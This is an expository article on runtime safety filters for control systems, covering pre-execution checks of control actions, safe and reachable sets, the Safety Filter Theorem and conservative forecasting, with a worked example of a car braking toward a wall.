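# Checking control actions against conservative forecasts of the next system state

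## Checking a control action before it runs

A control system measures a machine or process and sends it commands, often many times a second, to make it behave as its designers want. Examples include cruise control, autopilots and the software that steers warehouse robots. Some control systems have a component between the part that chooses commands and the motors or valves that carry them out. This component forecasts the state that a proposed command would lead to, assuming the worst case within stated bounds, and tests whether that state is acceptable. A command reaches the machine only after this test, which is called a pre-execution check.

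The primary controller chooses the commands. It may be a human operator, a conventional program or a neural network trained by trial and error. The check is useful when nobody can show that this controller will always act safely. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a self-driving car being off the highway or a powered prosthesis having forced its user's joint past its range of motion. Most designs also include a simpler backup controller that can keep the system out of the failure set, even if it does nothing else well. In a car, the backup controller might do nothing except apply the brakes.

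### One control cycle

Digital controllers work in cycles, and engineers give the number of cycles per second as the control rate, in hertz. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write the change from cycle k to the next as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

The state x is the set of variables sufficient to predict how the system will behave, such as position and speed. The action u is whatever the controller can set in each cycle, such as motor torque, braking force or the opening of a valve, within the limits of the hardware. The disturbance d is everything else that changes the state, including wind, worn parts, other road users and errors in the model. The function f is the model.

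The term d covers more than the listed examples. The same starting state and action can produce different outcomes on different occasions, so an exact rule in x and u alone may not exist, and d accounts for the difference. If the range of d is wide enough, the equation fits any recorded history. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the disturbance is the next state itself. That model is never wrong, but it is useless for checking actions because under it every action might end in failure.

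A cycle with a pre-execution check begins when sensors measure the state x(k). The primary controller then proposes an action, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the desired input. The checker uses a model to compute the state that would follow, a calculation the paper calls a probe step. It then checks that this state lies outside the failure set and inside a safe set, from which some controller can keep the system out of failure for all future time. Finally, the checker outputs the actual input, which the machine applies until the next cycle. The checker is a function that takes the state and the desired input and returns the actual input. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one.

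Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading straight for a wall. Suppose the car can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second squared, each control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the car is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1.9 metres per second. The primary controller's proposed action is to coast. With no disturbance, the car will be 1.81 metres from the wall at the next cycle, and full braking from there would stop it in 1.805 metres, so coasting passes the check with half a centimetre to spare.

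If there is also a slight slope that may accelerate the car towards the wall by up to 0.05 metres per second squared, the same proposal to coast fails. In the worst case, the car would gain a little speed and brake less well, so it would need 1.91 metres to stop and have only 1.81. The checker sends the braking command instead, after which the car needs at most 1.71 metres to stop and still has 1.81. The car never touches the wall in this calculation. The checker rejects coasting because one more cycle of it could leave the car unable to stop in time.

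The equation describes the system only at discrete time steps. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a 0.1-second step, so it could pass through a thin barrier between two states that both look safe. Hsu and colleagues therefore caution that designers must also ensure safety between time steps.

### Permit, modify, delay, block

The checker can respond to a proposal in four ways, and each has a familiar counterpart.

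- **Permit.** A driver presses the accelerator on a clear road and the car accelerates accordingly. In a well-designed system this is the response nearly all the time.
- **Modify.** A driver facing a shop front presses the accelerator instead of the brake, and the car cuts the power. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* describes a regulation on such systems, which detect objects in front of and behind the vehicle; in Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than others to make this mistake. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* gives 23 June 2025 as the date the rule came into force.
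- **Delay.** A railway signaller asks for a green signal at a junction. The signal stays red until the points are in position and the route is free of conflicting movements.
- **Block.** A passenger presses the door button while the lift is moving, and the doors stay shut.

The borders between these are not sharp. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* lists speed, gear direction, pedal position, steering angle and obstacle distance among the inputs of a pedal-error controller. The controller can warn the driver, reduce torque (which modifies the driver's action), cut torque to zero (which blocks it), or apply the brakes. The everyday devices also use much cruder forecasts than the car example above. A lift's door interlock, for example, contains no model of motion. Its designers made the forecast once, when they concluded that open doors on a moving lift are dangerous, and built that conclusion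 into the mechanism.

What a checker can enforce depends on how it can respond. Computer scientists have studied this for programs, where a monitor watches a sequence of events. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) cites Schneider's result that a monitor able only to abort the program enforces exactly the safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Monitors that can change the sequence in other ways can enforce more, including some rules that something good must eventually happen. The paper also separates actions that a monitor may suppress from those it can only observe. The same distinction applies to machines, since a controller can withhold its own thrust but can't stop a gust of wind. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) covers rules about both discrete events and continuous change. Its enforcer may suppress, delay or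 insert events, and it treats the system that produces them as a black box.

Aborting is a much weaker remedy for a physical system than for a program. A halted program usually does no further harm, but an aircraft keeps flying when its controller stops sending commands, and even zero thrust is an action with consequences. If the checker blocks or delays a proposed action, the system must send the motors another command in the same cycle, so it needs a backup controller.

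### Two kinds of error

A false alarm occurs when the checker intervenes but no failure was coming. A missed detection occurs when a failure is coming but the checker does not intervene. These are Type I and Type II errors, respectively, with "no failure is imminent" as the null hypothesis.

The tolerable rates of missed dangers and needless interventions depend on the application. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft. Failing to detect a person in a lift doorway is serious, while a needless stop only sends people to the stairs. In aircraft, one pilot thought a single false recovery would likely lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove its protection altogether.

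Worst-case forecasts deliberately accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer unsafe actions. In the car example, the checker brakes because the slope might be pushing at full strength, though on most days it would not be. Even a checker with a perfect model and exact bounds on d will sometimes intervene in ways that look unnecessary in hindsight. These false alarms are hard to count in service because once the checker has replaced an action, nobody observes what the original action would have done.

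### Alarms and advance proofs

An ordinary alarm or cut-out, such as a thermal fuse, reacts once a measured quantity has crossed a limit. The pre-execution check evaluates a predicted state while the proposed action can still be changed. In practice the difference is one of degree, because a monitor that reacts to a limit can also depend on a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that react when the state crosses a boundary, which designers have placed far enough short of the real danger to give the recovery time to work. The designers set this fixed margin by working out beforehand how far the system could travel before the backup controller takes effect.

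Engineers normally verify that a system meets its requirements before it enters service, using testing, simulation or mathematical proof. A proof covers every state within its assumptions and adds no computation at run time, but it requires a controller that people can analyse. A runtime check, by contrast, examines only the proposed action in the current state. Engineers must still verify the checker, the backup controller and the model that both use in advance.

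### Why engineers split safety from performance

Directly verifying a complex controller is often infeasible. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so test flights alone cannot show that a controller meets this standard. Large neural networks are often hard to verify by mathematical proof as well.

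With a pre-execution check, the primary controller handles speed, comfort, economy or whatever the task requires, and the checker handles only safety. The checker is usually easier to verify because the proof can leave out the task and its objectives. The proof also makes no assumptions about where the proposed actions come from, so it doesn't get harder as the primary controller gets more complicated, and engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof. They do have to revisit the proof if they change the machine, the failure set or the bounds on the disturbance.

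The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet, depends on this arrangement. Its operators could not verify every program that users submit, and asking users to prove their code correct would defeat the lab's purpose. Instead, the operators treat each program as a black box and filter its commands so that the robots do not collide.

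Hsu and colleagues make a formal case for separating safety from performance. Without a filter, the designer must find a control policy π that optimises a performance measure J while satisfying the safety condition. With a perfect filter φ, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set, the designer can optimise J without the safety condition, as long as every action passes through φ first. The best achievable performance is the same in both problems. Engineers can also treat uncertainty differently for performance and safety, judging fuel use over typical winds and safety over the worst wind within the bounds.

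The weak point of this argument is that it assumes a perfect filter. Hsu and colleagues concede that nobody can compute one in reasonable time for most systems of practical interest. The filters engineers build reject some safe actions, and a primary controller designed without considering the filter may keep proposing actions that trigger it. Some researchers therefore design controllers that take the filter into account, which improves performance but gives up part of the independence that made separating the two attractive.

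A checker also adds hardware and software that can fail, and it gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple, fully verifiable controller would do the job, and they do not think it removes the need for some confidence in the primary controller. They also ask how the checker itself will be checked. Advocates of switching designs address this by keeping the switching logic simple and planning a small number of backup actions in advance, so that conventional methods can verify both.

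### One idea under several names

Researchers in several fields developed this arrangement, sometimes without knowing of each other's work, so it has several names. "Runtime assurance" is common in aerospace, and "safety filter" is common in control theory and robotics. The Simplex architecture is the version that switches between a primary and a backup controller. "Shield" comes from work on formal methods and reinforcement learning, and usually means a filter computed from a finite model and a formal safety rule. Barrier and predictive filters, which adjust an action instead of switching controllers, are named after the mathematics they use.

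These terms overlap and have no agreed hierarchy. Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one category of runtime assurance, while Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" for nearly everything. They include model predictive shielding, a method that simulates a backup controller forward and needs no finite model. The primary controller is also called the advanced, nominal, complex or unverified controller, and the backup controller is also called the recovery, reversionary, safety or verified controller.

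## Why the next state must be recoverable

A checker needs to test whether the forecast next state lies in a safe set because testing only whether it is outside the failure set would permit actions that make failure unavoidable. A system can be outside the failure set and still have no way to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The second aircraft may be slightly more than 30 metres from the first but closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent will keep it outside that distance.

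Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle could follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. A single collision-free path is enough to show that a state is not an inevitable collision state. Control engineers call the set of states outside the failure set the constraint set. Hsu and colleagues warn against confusing it with a safe set, which must also exclude states from which failure is inevitable.

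### The car and the wall

The earlier example of a car heading for a wall is simple enough that we can work out exactly which states are doomed. As before, the acceleration u lies between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. Let d be the car's distance from the wall and v its speed towards the wall. The car fails if d becomes negative, so it can stop exactly at the wall without failing.

At full braking the car loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, so it takes v seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero and averages v/2, so it covers v²/2 metres. No other permitted sequence of actions stops it in a shorter distance, because weaker braking at any moment leaves the car moving faster afterwards. The car can therefore avoid the wall exactly when v²/2 ≤ d, or

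v² ≤ 2d.

If the car is standing still or moving away from the wall, any distance of zero or more is safe. If it is moving towards the wall, the highest safe speed is 2 metres per second at 2 metres away and 1 metre per second at half a metre.

The car's starting state in that example, 2.0 metres away at 1.9 metres per second, is safe, since 3.61 is less than 4.00. Over a 0.1-second cycle its distance falls by 0.1v + 0.005u and its speed rises by 0.1u, which gives these forecasts:

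| Proposed action | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Speed² | 2 × distance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate fully (u = 1) | 1.805 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.61 | Refuse |
| Coast (u = 0) | 1.810 | 1.9 | 3.61 | 3.62 | Permit |
| Brake fully (u = −1) | 1.815 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 3.63 | Permit |

A test for collision alone would permit all three, since each leaves the car about 1.8 metres from the wall. But after one cycle of full acceleration, the car needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1.805. Even if it braked fully from then on, it would hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at 0.6 metres per second. If the primary controller kept accelerating, the collision test would permit eight cycles and reject the ninth. By then the car would be 16 centimetres from the wall, moving at 2.7 metres per second and needing more than 3.6 metres to stop.

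Coasting passes, but it uses up nearly all the slack. The quantity 2d − v² falls from 0.39 to 0.01, and a second cycle of coasting would make it negative, so the checker would refuse that. Full braking leaves the quantity unchanged:

2(d − 0.1v + 0.005) − (v − 0.1)² = 2d − v².

The half centimetre to spare after one cycle of coasting therefore remains when the car stops. Testing only the end of each cycle is enough here because 2d − v² never increases while the car is approaching, so if it is non-negative at the end of a cycle, it was non-negative throughout.

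### Invariant and controlled-invariant sets

The states with v² ≤ 2d form an invariant set under a controller that brakes fully until the car stops and then holds it still. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the general definitions for systems that move in time steps. Ignoring disturbances for now, a set A is invariant under a controller π if

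f(x, π(x)) is in A for every state x in A.

It is controlled-invariant if every state x in A has at least one permitted action u such that

f(x, u) is in A.

Both conditions constrain only the next state, but they cover all later steps because the next state is in A, where the same condition applies again. A controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state is a safe set.

The constraint set itself is usually not controlled-invariant. For the car, it contains every state with d ≥ 0, including one where the car is 10 centimetres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. From that state, no action can keep the car in the set for long.

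The size of an invariant set depends on the controller. A backup controller that brakes at half strength needs v² metres to stop the car, so its invariant set is v² ≤ d. The state in the example, 2.0 metres away at 1.9 metres per second, is outside this smaller set, so a checker that used this set would have intervened much earlier.

The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because every state in either one has an action that keeps the system in that set. The union of all safe sets is therefore the largest safe set, called the viability kernel. For the car, it consists of the states where v² ≤ 2d and those where the car has not passed the wall and is not moving towards it.

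No controller can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some controller could keep the system out of failure forever from such a state. All the states the system might then visit would form a safe set, and adding them to the largest safe set would make it larger, which is impossible. The paper also shows that the perfect filter described earlier gives the primary controller as much freedom as possible while keeping the system safe forever.

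Finding some safe set is usually easy, but finding one large enough for the machine to do its job in is difficult. A robot in a static room is safe as long as it touches nothing and never moves, but Hsu and colleagues point out that such a robot is also useless. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic.

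### Explicit and implicit tests

The test used on the car so far is explicit, meaning that engineers work out a safe set in advance and store it as a function h that is non-negative on the set and negative outside it. At run time the checker forecasts the next state and evaluates h there. For an approaching car, h is 2d − v².

Most systems have no formula this simple, so engineers must compute the set numerically or settle for a smaller one. Wang and colleagues computed it for a model of a car on a race track, with two state variables for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. Their grid had about 159 million points. Each added variable multiplies that number, and they put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

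Another set came from a formula instead of a grid. The formula ignored the limits on how hard the car could accelerate and turn, and its set contained many states outside the numerically computed set. A checker that relied on the formula's set would permit actions leading to states from which the real car could not recover.

The implicit test needs no stored description of the whole safe set. The checker forecasts the state that the proposed action would lead to, then simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed number of cycles. It permits the action if two conditions hold:

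- no simulated state is in the failure set;
- the last simulated state is in a terminal set, a small safe set that the designers already know to be invariant under the backup controller.

For the car, Hobbs and colleagues use the terminal set in which the car has not passed the wall and is not moving towards it. If the primary controller proposes coasting, the simulation starts 1.81 metres from the wall at 1.9 metres per second, and 19 cycles of braking stop the car half a centimetre short of the wall, so the checker permits coasting. If the controller proposes full acceleration, the simulation starts 1.805 metres from the wall at 2.0 metres per second, and the car passes the wall on the 14th cycle of braking, so the checker refuses the proposal. In this example the two tests agree on every state if the simulation is long enough, because full braking is the best possible backup. With the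 half-strength backup, the implicit test would permit only next states with v² ≤ d.

The guarantee holds for all time even though the simulation lasts only a finite number of cycles. The simulated states cover the time until the system reaches the terminal set, and because that set is invariant, the backup controller can then keep the system there forever. For the same reason, the backup always has a valid plan. After one cycle of a recovery, the rest of it is still valid, and adding one more cycle inside the terminal set makes it as long as before. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses this argument to prove all-time safety for its filter by induction on the time step.

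Without the terminal set, the guarantee lasts only as long as the simulation. Suppose the checker simulates only one second of braking and checks only for collisions. After a cycle of full acceleration, that second of braking leaves the simulated car 0.305 metres from the wall, still moving at 1 metre per second. The car needs 0.5 metres to stop, but the checker permits the action because no collision occurred in the simulation. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) makes the general point that a simulated recovery that violates no constraint certifies only the period it covers and does not by itself ensure that the filter will still have an acceptable action later.

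Adding the terminal condition to the same one-second simulation causes false alarms instead of missed detections. The checker would reject any action leading to a speed above 1 metre per second, even with the wall a kilometre away, because the simulated car could not stop within one second to reach the terminal set. According to the sampling-based filter paper, the simulation for a backup that works by braking should last longer than the time needed to stop at maximum braking.

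Some machines cannot stop, so they need a terminal set in which they keep moving. A fixed-wing aircraft can use a loiter circle clear of terrain, and a spacecraft can use a safe orbit. The race car in Wang and colleagues' model had a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, so its backup controller slowed it almost to that speed while steering away from the edge of the track. Its terminal set contained slow states heading along the track or inwards. For vehicles that can stop, Hobbs and colleagues note that a set consisting only of rest states has no volume, so the slightest push takes the system out of it. They recommend showing that the backup controller draws the system back, or finding a larger invariant region around the rest states.

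The choice between explicit and implicit tests is largely about when to do the computation. A larger terminal set takes more computation in advance but shortens the simulation, and if the set is large enough to need no simulation, the test becomes explicit. Implicit tests suit complex machines and changing surroundings because engineers can update the simulation without recomputing a safe set. However, forecast errors can grow as the simulation gets longer. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for predictive safety filters, which search for a recovery plan instead of simulating a fixed backup. These filters need only a small, simple terminal set because planning at run time enlarges the region they can certify.

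### The Safety Filter Theorem

Hsu and colleagues prove a general result that covers both kinds of test. Their Safety Filter Theorem concerns a filter made up of a backup controller, a monitor that passes or fails any action in any state, and a rule that selects the actual action. Call a state recoverable if the backup controller, taking over there, would keep the system out of the failure set forever under every allowed disturbance. The filter must meet two conditions:

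1. The monitor passes an action only if the current state is outside the failure set and every state the action could lead to is recoverable.
2. Whenever the backup controller's own action would pass the monitor, the action that the filter sends to the machine passes too.

The theorem is that if the backup's action passes the monitor when the system starts, the system will never enter the failure set, whatever the primary controller proposes.

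The proof is by induction over control cycles. A recoverable state is never a failure state, so we only need to show that the state is recoverable in every cycle. It is recoverable at the start because the backup's action passes the monitor, which means the system is not in failure and the backup's first step leads to a recoverable state.

Now suppose the state is recoverable in cycle k and the primary controller proposes an action. If the action passes the monitor and the filter sends it on, condition 1 ensures that the next state is recoverable for every allowed disturbance. If the action fails, the simplest kind of filter sends the backup's action instead. Because the backup could keep the system safe forever from the current state, it can still do so after one step of its plan. In either case, the state is recoverable in cycle k + 1, and the same argument applies to every later cycle.

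Filters that substitute some other action need more care. Condition 1 prevents the monitor from passing dangerous actions, but does not require it to pass safe ones. A very cautious monitor might fail every action in some recoverable state, including the backup's. Condition 2 would then place no restriction on the filter's output, and the induction would no longer hold. Hsu and colleagues' argument relies on the backup's action continuing to pass, as it does in their worked examples. The designer of a new filter has to check that this holds, or have the filter apply the backup whenever no action passes.

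The filter only has to preserve the option of using the backup, so the backup may never have to act. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring a building without a map. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. This known free space can only grow as the robot explores, so a stopping plan that is valid in one cycle stays valid in the next, whatever the unexplored space contains.

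The theorem also extends to rules about sequences of events. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it by treating a history as a failure if no continuation could satisfy the rule. This works for rules that a condition must always hold and for rules with deadlines. Rules that an event must happen eventually, with no deadline, are harder because the system could keep the event possible forever without bringing it about, and the filter would not intervene.

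### What the proof takes for granted

The system must start in a recoverable state. If someone releases the car 2.0 metres from the wall at 2.1 metres per second, v² is 4.41, which exceeds the 2d value of 4.00, so no filter can stop the car before it hits the wall. Many machines meet this condition by starting at rest in a clear space. The condition needs more attention when engineers switch a filter on while the machine is moving, or when an obstacle appears suddenly.

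The backup controller must also be available in every cycle, because the proof assumes the system can switch to it in any of them. The brakes have to work, and the computer has to deliver the backup's command before the cycle ends. If the backup calculates a new recovery plan every cycle, it may sometimes fail to find one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the system can then follow the most recent plan that passed the check until it reaches the terminal set. An unverified program, such as a neural network, can therefore propose recovery plans, provided the system checks each plan before relying on it and keeps the last one that passed.

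Finally, the model must be valid and the real disturbances must stay within the assumed bounds. Hsu and colleagues regard these bounds as part of a machine's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it has to work correctly, and they reject the complaint that formal guarantees promise "absolute safety". Outside those conditions the guarantee does not hold, even if the error is small. Suppose the checker permits the car to coast to 1.81 metres from the wall at 1.9 metres per second, based on a braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, but worn pads deliver only 0.9. The car now needs 2.01 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

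## Making the forecast conservative

A checker can allow for worn brake pads, slopes and gusts by forecasting a set of states instead of one. Suppose the car's real acceleration may differ from the commanded value by up to 0.1 metres per second squared in either direction, enough to cover the worn pads. The car is 2.0 metres from the wall and moving at 1.75 metres per second, and the primary controller proposes full acceleration. One cycle later, the car could be in any state between 1.8205 metres away at 1.84 metres per second and 1.8195 metres away at 1.86 metres per second. A conservative checker permits the action only if the car can recover from every state in that range.

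The safe set shrinks as well. In the worst case, full braking slows the car by only 0.9 metres per second every second, so stopping takes v²/1.8 metres. The car is then guaranteed to avoid the wall only when v² ≤ 1.8d.

| Proposed action | Forecast | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Speed² | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate fully | Nominal | 1.8200 | 1.85 | 3.42 | 3.64 | Permit |
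| Accelerate fully | Worst case | 1.8195 | 1.86 | 3.46 | 3.28 | Refuse |
| Coast | Nominal | 1.8250 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3.65 | Permit |
| Coast | Worst case | 1.8245 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 3.28 | Permit |

The limit is 2d in the nominal test and 1.8d in the worst-case test. Uncertainty about the next cycle raises the squared speed only from 3.42 to 3.46. Most of the difference between the tests comes from the lower limit, because it accounts for weak braking throughout the recovery.

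### Reachable sets

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system might then occupy under any allowed disturbance. Hsu and colleagues use these sets to extend the implicit test, which simulates the backup controller, to uncertain systems. If D is the set of allowed disturbances and π is the backup controller, the forecast starts from the current state x and the proposed action u:

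X(1) = all states f(x, u, d) with d in D,

X(j+1) = all states f(x′, π(x′), d) with x′ in X(j) and d in D.

The checker permits the action if none of these sets touches the failure set and the last one lies entirely inside the terminal set.

The sets usually widen as the forecast gets longer. If the car brakes with a fixed command, its speed after t seconds is uncertain by 0.1t metres per second either way, and its position by 0.05t² metres, which is 20 centimetres after two seconds. A backup controller that measures and corrects its errors can keep the sets narrower.

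### Where the uncertainty comes from

Because of measurement error, the forecast has to start from the set of all states consistent with the sensor readings, and the checker must permit an action only if it is safe from every one of them. If the car's distance reading could be wrong by 5 centimetres and its speed reading by 0.05 metres per second, the worst starting state is 1.95 metres away at 1.80 metres per second. Coasting then fails the worst-case test, with a squared speed of 3.28 against a limit of 3.19.

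The starting set must also include whatever the sensors cannot detect. Hsu and colleagues describe a method that uses the road layout and traffic rules to forecast where hidden road users could be. Such methods usually assume that the backup controller will not react to later observations, which makes the forecast more cautious than necessary.

Model error enters at every step. Hobbs and colleagues allow for it with a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible next states. Engineers often estimate the size of this set from recorded data, and Schoellig and colleagues list several ways to do so. Linear regression can give ranges for a model's coefficients, and a Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over possible models. These estimates also depend on assumptions. For example, Bayesian linear regression can underestimate the uncertainty if the engineers chose the wrong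 form of equation.

Outside forces such as wind enlarge the set of possible states in each cycle. A worst-case forecast must allow for every gust pushing the same way, even though gusts from opposite directions may largely cancel out over a long journey.

Other agents are often the largest source of uncertainty. The industrial standard ISO 13855 assumes that a person near a robot can move at up to 2.0 metres per second in any direction. Half a second after the last measurement, the person could therefore be anywhere within a metre of their measured position.

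Finally, the forecast has to cover the time between samples. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predict the positions of a worker's joints at 40-millisecond intervals. Between two predictions, they widen the earlier one at 2.0 metres per second, which adds at most 8 centimetres. The time between samples matters for statistical forecasts too. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) warns that its coverage guarantee applies only to the listed objects and times, not to the moments between them.

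### Boxes and the wrapping effect

Computers generally cannot calculate the exact reachable set of a system with bounded disturbances, so checkers use an over-approximation, a simpler shape that contains the whole set. The simplest is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. If every state in the box is acceptable, so is every state in the true set. The box also contains states that the system could never reach, which can cause false alarms.

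For the car, using a box does not make the forecast more conservative than necessary. The box's most dangerous corner combines the shortest distance to the wall with the highest speed, and the car can reach that state because a push towards the wall makes it both closer and faster.

The state of a load swinging from a crane, by contrast, moves around a circle when we plot position against speed in suitable units. Suppose the initial uncertainty is a square one unit wide, and there is no disturbance. After an eighth of a swing, the square has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 units wide. If the checker continues from this box instead of the tilted square, the box after the next eighth is 2 units wide. After a full swing, the box is 16 units wide, although the true set is once again the original square. Smaller steps make the final box even wider, about 480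 units with 360 steps of one degree.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. According to *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), the computed set may grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the exact set stays small. A checker that uses the oversized set can intervene far too early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe how accumulated errors trigger the backup controller prematurely and limit what the primary controller can do.

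Engineers can reduce the effect by splitting the initial set. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes how a program can forecast a box for each piece and take the union of the boxes. The smaller boxes fit more tightly, but the program has to calculate more of them.

Better shapes also help. A zonotope, built by adding line segments together, can rotate without any loss of accuracy. Each cycle's disturbance adds segments, though, so the program must occasionally simplify the shape. *RAZeR* (2026) shows that simplifying it to a box after every step brings the wrapping effect back. Taylor models suit sets with curved edges. They describe the set with a polynomial plus an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error. For linear systems, some algorithms avoid wrapping entirely, and *Fully-Automated Verification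 of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) uses one to meet any error limit the engineer chooses.

Tighter forecasts take longer to compute, sometimes much longer. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) reduces wrapping by following only the boundary of the set. On one of its test problems, the calculation took less than 0.31 seconds for horizons of up to 2 time units and about 20 seconds for a horizon of 4. A checker that must return a result within a tenth of a second could not use the longer forecast.

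Jäger and colleagues therefore do most of the reachability analysis before the system enters service. At run time, their checker assembles a safe region from the stored results, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Engineers can also use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute in advance the largest safe set under worst-case disturbances. This method treats safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games in the 1950s and 1960s, showed that a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, can be replaced by a question of degree, such as how close the pursuer gets.

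Hsu and colleagues give the calculation in discrete time. Let V(x, k) be the smallest safety margin from cycle k until the final cycle H if both sides play as well as possible. Then V(x, H) = g(x), and for earlier cycles

V(x, k) = min { g(x), max over u [ min over d V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) ] }.

The terms are as follows:

- g(x) is the margin in the current state, and it is negative inside the failure set. For the car, it is the distance to the wall.
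- V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) is the smallest margin from the next state onwards.
- The minimum over d picks the worst disturbance for a given action.
- The maximum over u picks the action whose worst case is best.
- The outer minimum keeps the current margin if it is smaller than any later one, so a later recovery cannot cancel out a collision now.

The minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so the opponent can choose the disturbance after seeing the action.

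If the car is approaching the wall and the horizon is long enough, V is d − v²/1.8. In the state from the table, full acceleration gives a worst-case value of −0.10 metres at the next cycle, coasting gives 0.10 and full braking gives 0.30. The maximum is 0.30, which is smaller than the current distance of 2.0 metres, so V is 0.30 metres. If the car takes its best action in every cycle, it stops at least 30 centimetres from the wall.

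The program starts at cycle H and works backwards until the values stop changing, which usually takes a finite number of steps. The largest safe set is then all states where V is at least zero. At run time, the checker permits an action if V is at least zero for every possible next state. Otherwise, it applies the action whose worst possible next state has the highest V. Apart from numerical error, this is the perfect filter described earlier.

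The usual method stores V on a grid, which limits it to about six state variables, as mentioned earlier. With 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion grid points, and a standard model of a four-rotor drone has twelve variables. Researchers have applied the method to larger systems by splitting them into smaller parts and by designing special hardware, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

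Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, so they can handle systems with many more variables. Some training methods need an explicit model, while others need only a simulator that they can run repeatedly. The margin g also helps training because it gives the network information about near misses as well as failures.

However, filters based on learned values of this kind come with no guarantees, as Hsu and colleagues say. If the network overestimates V in even one state that the system visits, the checker may permit an action from which the system cannot recover. Statistical theory can provide a probabilistic guarantee if the training and operating conditions come from the same distribution. Engineers can also use the neural network only to suggest a backup controller, then check that controller's reachable sets at run time. This restores the worst-case guarantee, but the over-approximation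 causes more false alarms.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee says that the system will stay out of the failure set for every sequence of disturbances within the bounds. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small failure probability δ. Designers express it as a chance constraint:

P(x(k) is outside the failure set for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Some designs apply the limit to each cycle separately, which gives a much weaker guarantee. At ten cycles per second, a limit of one failure per thousand cycles would allow an average of 36 failures an hour.

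Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees suit a robot vacuum cleaner better than a self-driving car, because rare failures may be acceptable in a vacuum cleaner. With cars, they worry about the "long tail" of unlikely but dangerous events. A car could fail every time it meets some rare situation and still have an acceptable average failure rate. But a worst-case guarantee depends on bounds that somebody has to choose. Wind has no obvious maximum speed, so engineers may set its bound from weather records, and the guarantee then depends on statistics too.

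#### Sampling

Engineers can estimate a failure probability by simulating the recovery many times with random disturbances. If 300 independent simulations all end safely, engineers can be about 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%, because a 1% failure rate would produce 300 straight successes only about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below one in a million would take about 3 million simulations, all successful. These estimates depend on drawing the disturbances from the right distribution.

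#### Conformal calibration

Models that predict probabilities are often miscalibrated. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that a region containing 90% of the predicted probability may not contain 90% of the true future states. Conformal calibration corrects for this using prediction errors on data not used in training.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses it to set the threshold of a learned filter. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches the threshold. The designers collect n hazardous actions that the filter has not seen, score them, and choose an acceptable miss rate δ. They calculate k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

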